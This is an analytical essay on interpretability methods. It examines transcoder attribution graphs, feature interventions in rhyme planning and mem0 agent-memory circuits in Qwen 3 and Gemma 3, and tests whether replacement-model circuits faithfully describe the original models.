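A graph with frozen attention patterns can't show why heads attend to the end of the first line, so Hanna and Ameisen tested this by intervention. They strongly reduced the features for the approaching end of the line and found the five heads whose attention to the end of the first line fell the most. Redirecting only these heads' attention to the start of the prompt reduced rhyming well below the original 100 percent (they had selected couplets that rhymed). But changing the features themselves reduced it by 20 to 30 percentage points more, so these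 heads explain only part of the effect.

To test for a plan, the researchers multiplied the rhyme features at the end of the first line by −3 and added the rhyme features from another couplet at seven times their original activation. The larger models then used the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. But when the researchers removed the last word and steered the model towards the new rhyme, it produced that rhyme about equally often after the original line and after the one written under steering. The rest of the line therefore did not suit the new rhyme any better, and the researchers found little sign of backward planning here.

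The multipliers were chosen by trying different values. The result shows that these directions can determine the rhyme when scaled by these multipliers, but not how much the model relies on them at their normal activations.

### Three operations on a memory

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* mainly studies mem0, software that lets a language model keep facts about a user between conversations. The model performs three operations, each in a separate run: it extracts facts from a conversation (Write), selects whether to add, update, delete or leave a stored fact (Manage), and answers a question from the stored facts (Read).

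For each operation, the researchers traced 200 graphs per model, using only prompts on which the model succeeded. They picked the ten features that recurred most often and set them to zero on 60 held-out prompts. They did the same with random active features from the same layers. The "causal gap" is the difference between the two average changes in the probability of the model's top prediction. For the Manage operation in the 0.6B model, the chosen features lowered this probability by 0.209 and the random ones raised it by 0.050, so the gap is 0.259.

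| Qwen 3 model | Write | Manage | Read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 |
| 4B | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 |
| 8B | 0.224 | 0.172 | 0.142 |
| 14B | 0.351 | 0.048 | 0.146 |

Only the gaps for Write and Read in the 0.6B model are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers conclude that, with mem0, small models can decide what to do with a memory before they can reliably extract or use its content. Google's Gemma 3 showed the same order, with gaps of 0.06, 0.27 and 0.05 in the 1B model and 0.29, 0.41 and 0.33 in the 4B model.

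In the 8B model, the Write circuit runs from features for first-person subjects in layer 22, through features for particular words in layer 28, to a group of features in layer 34. Read also uses this last group. When the researchers copied the activations of ten of its features from one Read prompt to another, the top prediction changed in 110 of 200 cases, but never to the other prompt's answer. Copying the activations of other features from those layers changed none of the top predictions. The ten features affect the prediction, but they do not seem to carry the answer.

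The researchers also used the circuits to identify which operation caused a wrong answer. For each of 193 wrong answers from the 8B model, they switched off 30 features for each operation in turn. They attributed the error to the operation whose features, when switched off, lowered the answer's probability most. This matched the labelled cause in 76.2 percent of cases, compared with 73.1 percent for a language model that read the full record, a difference of six cases. The method could be useful even if the circuits are wrong, because it only requires the effects of switching features off to correlate with the kind of failure.

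### What 98.7 percent agreement can't rule out

Poor transcoders might explain why the Write and Read circuits are missing in the 0.6B model. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* rejects this explanation because the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's in 98.7 percent of cases. With 50 prompts per operation, that is 148 of 150.

The paper doesn't say whether the replacement model in this test included error nodes. If it did, the agreement isn't evidence about the transcoders, because error nodes would make the outputs match even with an untrained transcoder. The two mismatches could then be due to rounding. Without error nodes, 98.7 percent would be an impressive result, but it would still measure agreement between outputs, not how the transcoder divides the computation into features.

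That division can determine whether this method finds a circuit. Suppose two transcoders for the same model each add 10 to the score of the correct token, which then leads its only rival by 5. One transcoder uses ten features that add 1 each, and the other uses a hundred that add 0.1 each. Both replacement models have exactly the same output, but setting ten features to zero has very different effects:

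| | Lead before | Lead after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten features | 5 | −5 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| A hundred features | 5 | 4 | 0.993 | 0.982 |

The probability falls by about 0.99 in the first case and by only 0.01 in the second. The second result would look like the Read gap of 0.012 in the 0.6B model, even though the transcoder's features perform all of the computation.

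Other results in the same paper suggest that this concern is real. Setting 100 features to zero instead of ten raised the Write gap in the 8B model from 0.224 to 0.358. The researchers ran this comparison on the three larger models but not on the 0.6B model, whose most common Write features are spread over ten layers. Using a different set of transcoders on the same model, Gemma 3 4B, reduced the Write gap from 0.29 to 0.20 and the Read gap from 0.33 to 0.22. The Qwen 3 comparison also mixes two kinds of transcoder, with sparser ones for the 0.6B and 14B models than for the 4B and 8B models.

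The 0.6B model's features also have some effect. In a test of the full memory system, multiplying the model's Write and Read features by five reduced the share of facts it recalled from 0.540 to 0.218, whereas multiplying random features changed it by less than a percentage point. But multiplying the Write and Read features by ten left the share at 0.546, which is hard to explain.

There is better evidence that the transcoders do not fully explain the absence. The same 0.6B transcoders revealed a Manage circuit, and the 14B model's transcoders, which are also of the sparser kind, show clear Write and Read circuits. The order in Gemma 3 also supports this. However, the 0.6B model showed a sizeable Write gap with A-MEM, a different memory system that asks for keywords instead of full sentences. So the absence may depend on output format as well as model size.

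The results support the narrower conclusion that the ten features appearing most often in these transcoders' graphs had no measurable effect on Write or Read under mem0. Hanna and Ameisen are more cautious about a similar gap. Their graphs contained planning features for the number 1 more often than for larger numbers, and they say it is unclear whether the models lack features for larger numbers or the transcoders failed to capture them.

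### Agreement near and far from a perturbation

A more direct test of a decomposition is to perturb the original model and the local replacement model in the same way, as Ameisen and colleagues did with their 18-layer model. They report a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later and a normalised squared error of about 0.4.

These figures fit together if the predicted effect has roughly the right size. For two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8, the squared distance is

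    1² + 1² − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4

The predicted direction is then off by about 37 degrees, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.8. The direction became gradually less accurate over later layers, but the predicted size became much less accurate, especially with larger transcoders. If the predicted effect were three times too large, the same cosine similarity would give a normalised squared error of 1 + 9 − 4.8 = 5.2. The researchers suspect that the frozen layer normalisation causes the problem, since the original model rescales its residual stream after a change and the local replacement model does not.

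These figures are for cross-layer transcoders, though per-layer ones did about as well on the direction of the effects. The graphs were still useful for choosing what to test. A feature's total influence on the output, including indirect paths, predicted the effect of removing it much better than its direct edges or its activation.

The distance between layers matters for the Qwen 3 circuits too. The path for Write in the 8B model goes from layer 22 to 28 and then to 34, so close agreement between predicted and measured effects one layer later would be little evidence for these steps. The Qwen 3 transcoders would also need their own perturbation tests, because agreement in Anthropic's model doesn't show how well they predict the effects of a change.

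### Does a graph explain only the substitute?

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) make a philosophical argument mainly against a method that describes a model's activations in English sentences, but they begin with transcoder circuits. They argue that a graph built from a substitute model explains the substitute first, and explains the original only if the substitute is faithful to it. Matching outputs can't establish faithfulness, because different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. They compare the substitute to a model organism in biology, which researchers use to draw conclusions about another species based on a similarity they seldom test.

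Researchers can reply that they intervene on the original model. In the Dallas example, when they replaced the "Texas" feature with one for California, Claude 3.5 Haiku itself answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld accept that these interventions help, since a substitute model with the wrong mechanism would tend to predict effects that do not appear. But they think the interventions only partly solve the problem, because the features still belong to the transcoder.

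This seems right, and the remaining problem mostly concerns what happens before the intervention. The answer "Sacramento" shows how Claude's later layers respond to the new vector. It doesn't show that Claude's own MLP layers get from Dallas to Texas in the way the graph indicates. Steering the verb features in the MIT licence has the same limitation.

The argument is less fair to the researchers who built the method, because Ameisen and colleagues do not treat matching outputs as proof of a shared mechanism. That is why they ran perturbation tests. Two different mechanisms are less likely to agree on many perturbations than on the original outputs, although they could still agree on the ones tested.

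The reply also works only if the intervention takes place in the original model. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* describes its interventions in one passage as adding the change to the MLP layer's output, and in another as taking place "on the replacement model" with attention frozen. In the original model, the later MLP layers would respond to the change, whereas in a local replacement model, transcoders would respond in their place and the error nodes would stay constant. If the interventions were done on the replacement model, the causal gaps would show how the features affect that model, and one would have to repeat the experiment on the original to draw conclusions about Qwen 3.

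### Checks for each kind of claim

The two studies make several kinds of causal claim, and no single experiment can support them all.

| Claim | What would support it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| A feature's direction affects the output | Adding it in the original model has more effect than adding random vectors of the same length | Both studies compared it with random active features, but neither matched the length of the added vectors |
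| The effect passes through particular later features | Holding just those features fixed removes the expected part of the effect | The planning study held all other features fixed at once |
| The MLP layer computes the feature from the inputs in the graph | Changing those inputs changes the real layer's output along the decoder vector as predicted | Neither study tested this |
| The model has no other route | Removing the circuit eliminates the behaviour, even when attention can change | The interventions mostly weakened the behaviour |
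| A smaller model lacks the circuit | The search still fails with other transcoders and larger groups of features, and with methods that don't use transcoders | The memory study varied the transcoder only on Gemma 3 4B |

The missing test of the MLP layer would be fairly simple for the "accountant" feature. Suppose the feature's activation is 2.0, and features for "financial records" contribute 1.5 of that in the graph. One could subtract their contribution from the layer's input and run the real MLP layer again. If the graph is accurate at this step, the layer's output should change by about −1.5 · d, where d is the "accountant" feature's decoder vector. If the output along d barely changes, the edge describes only the transcoder, even if adding or removing the "accountant" feature reliably changes the article.
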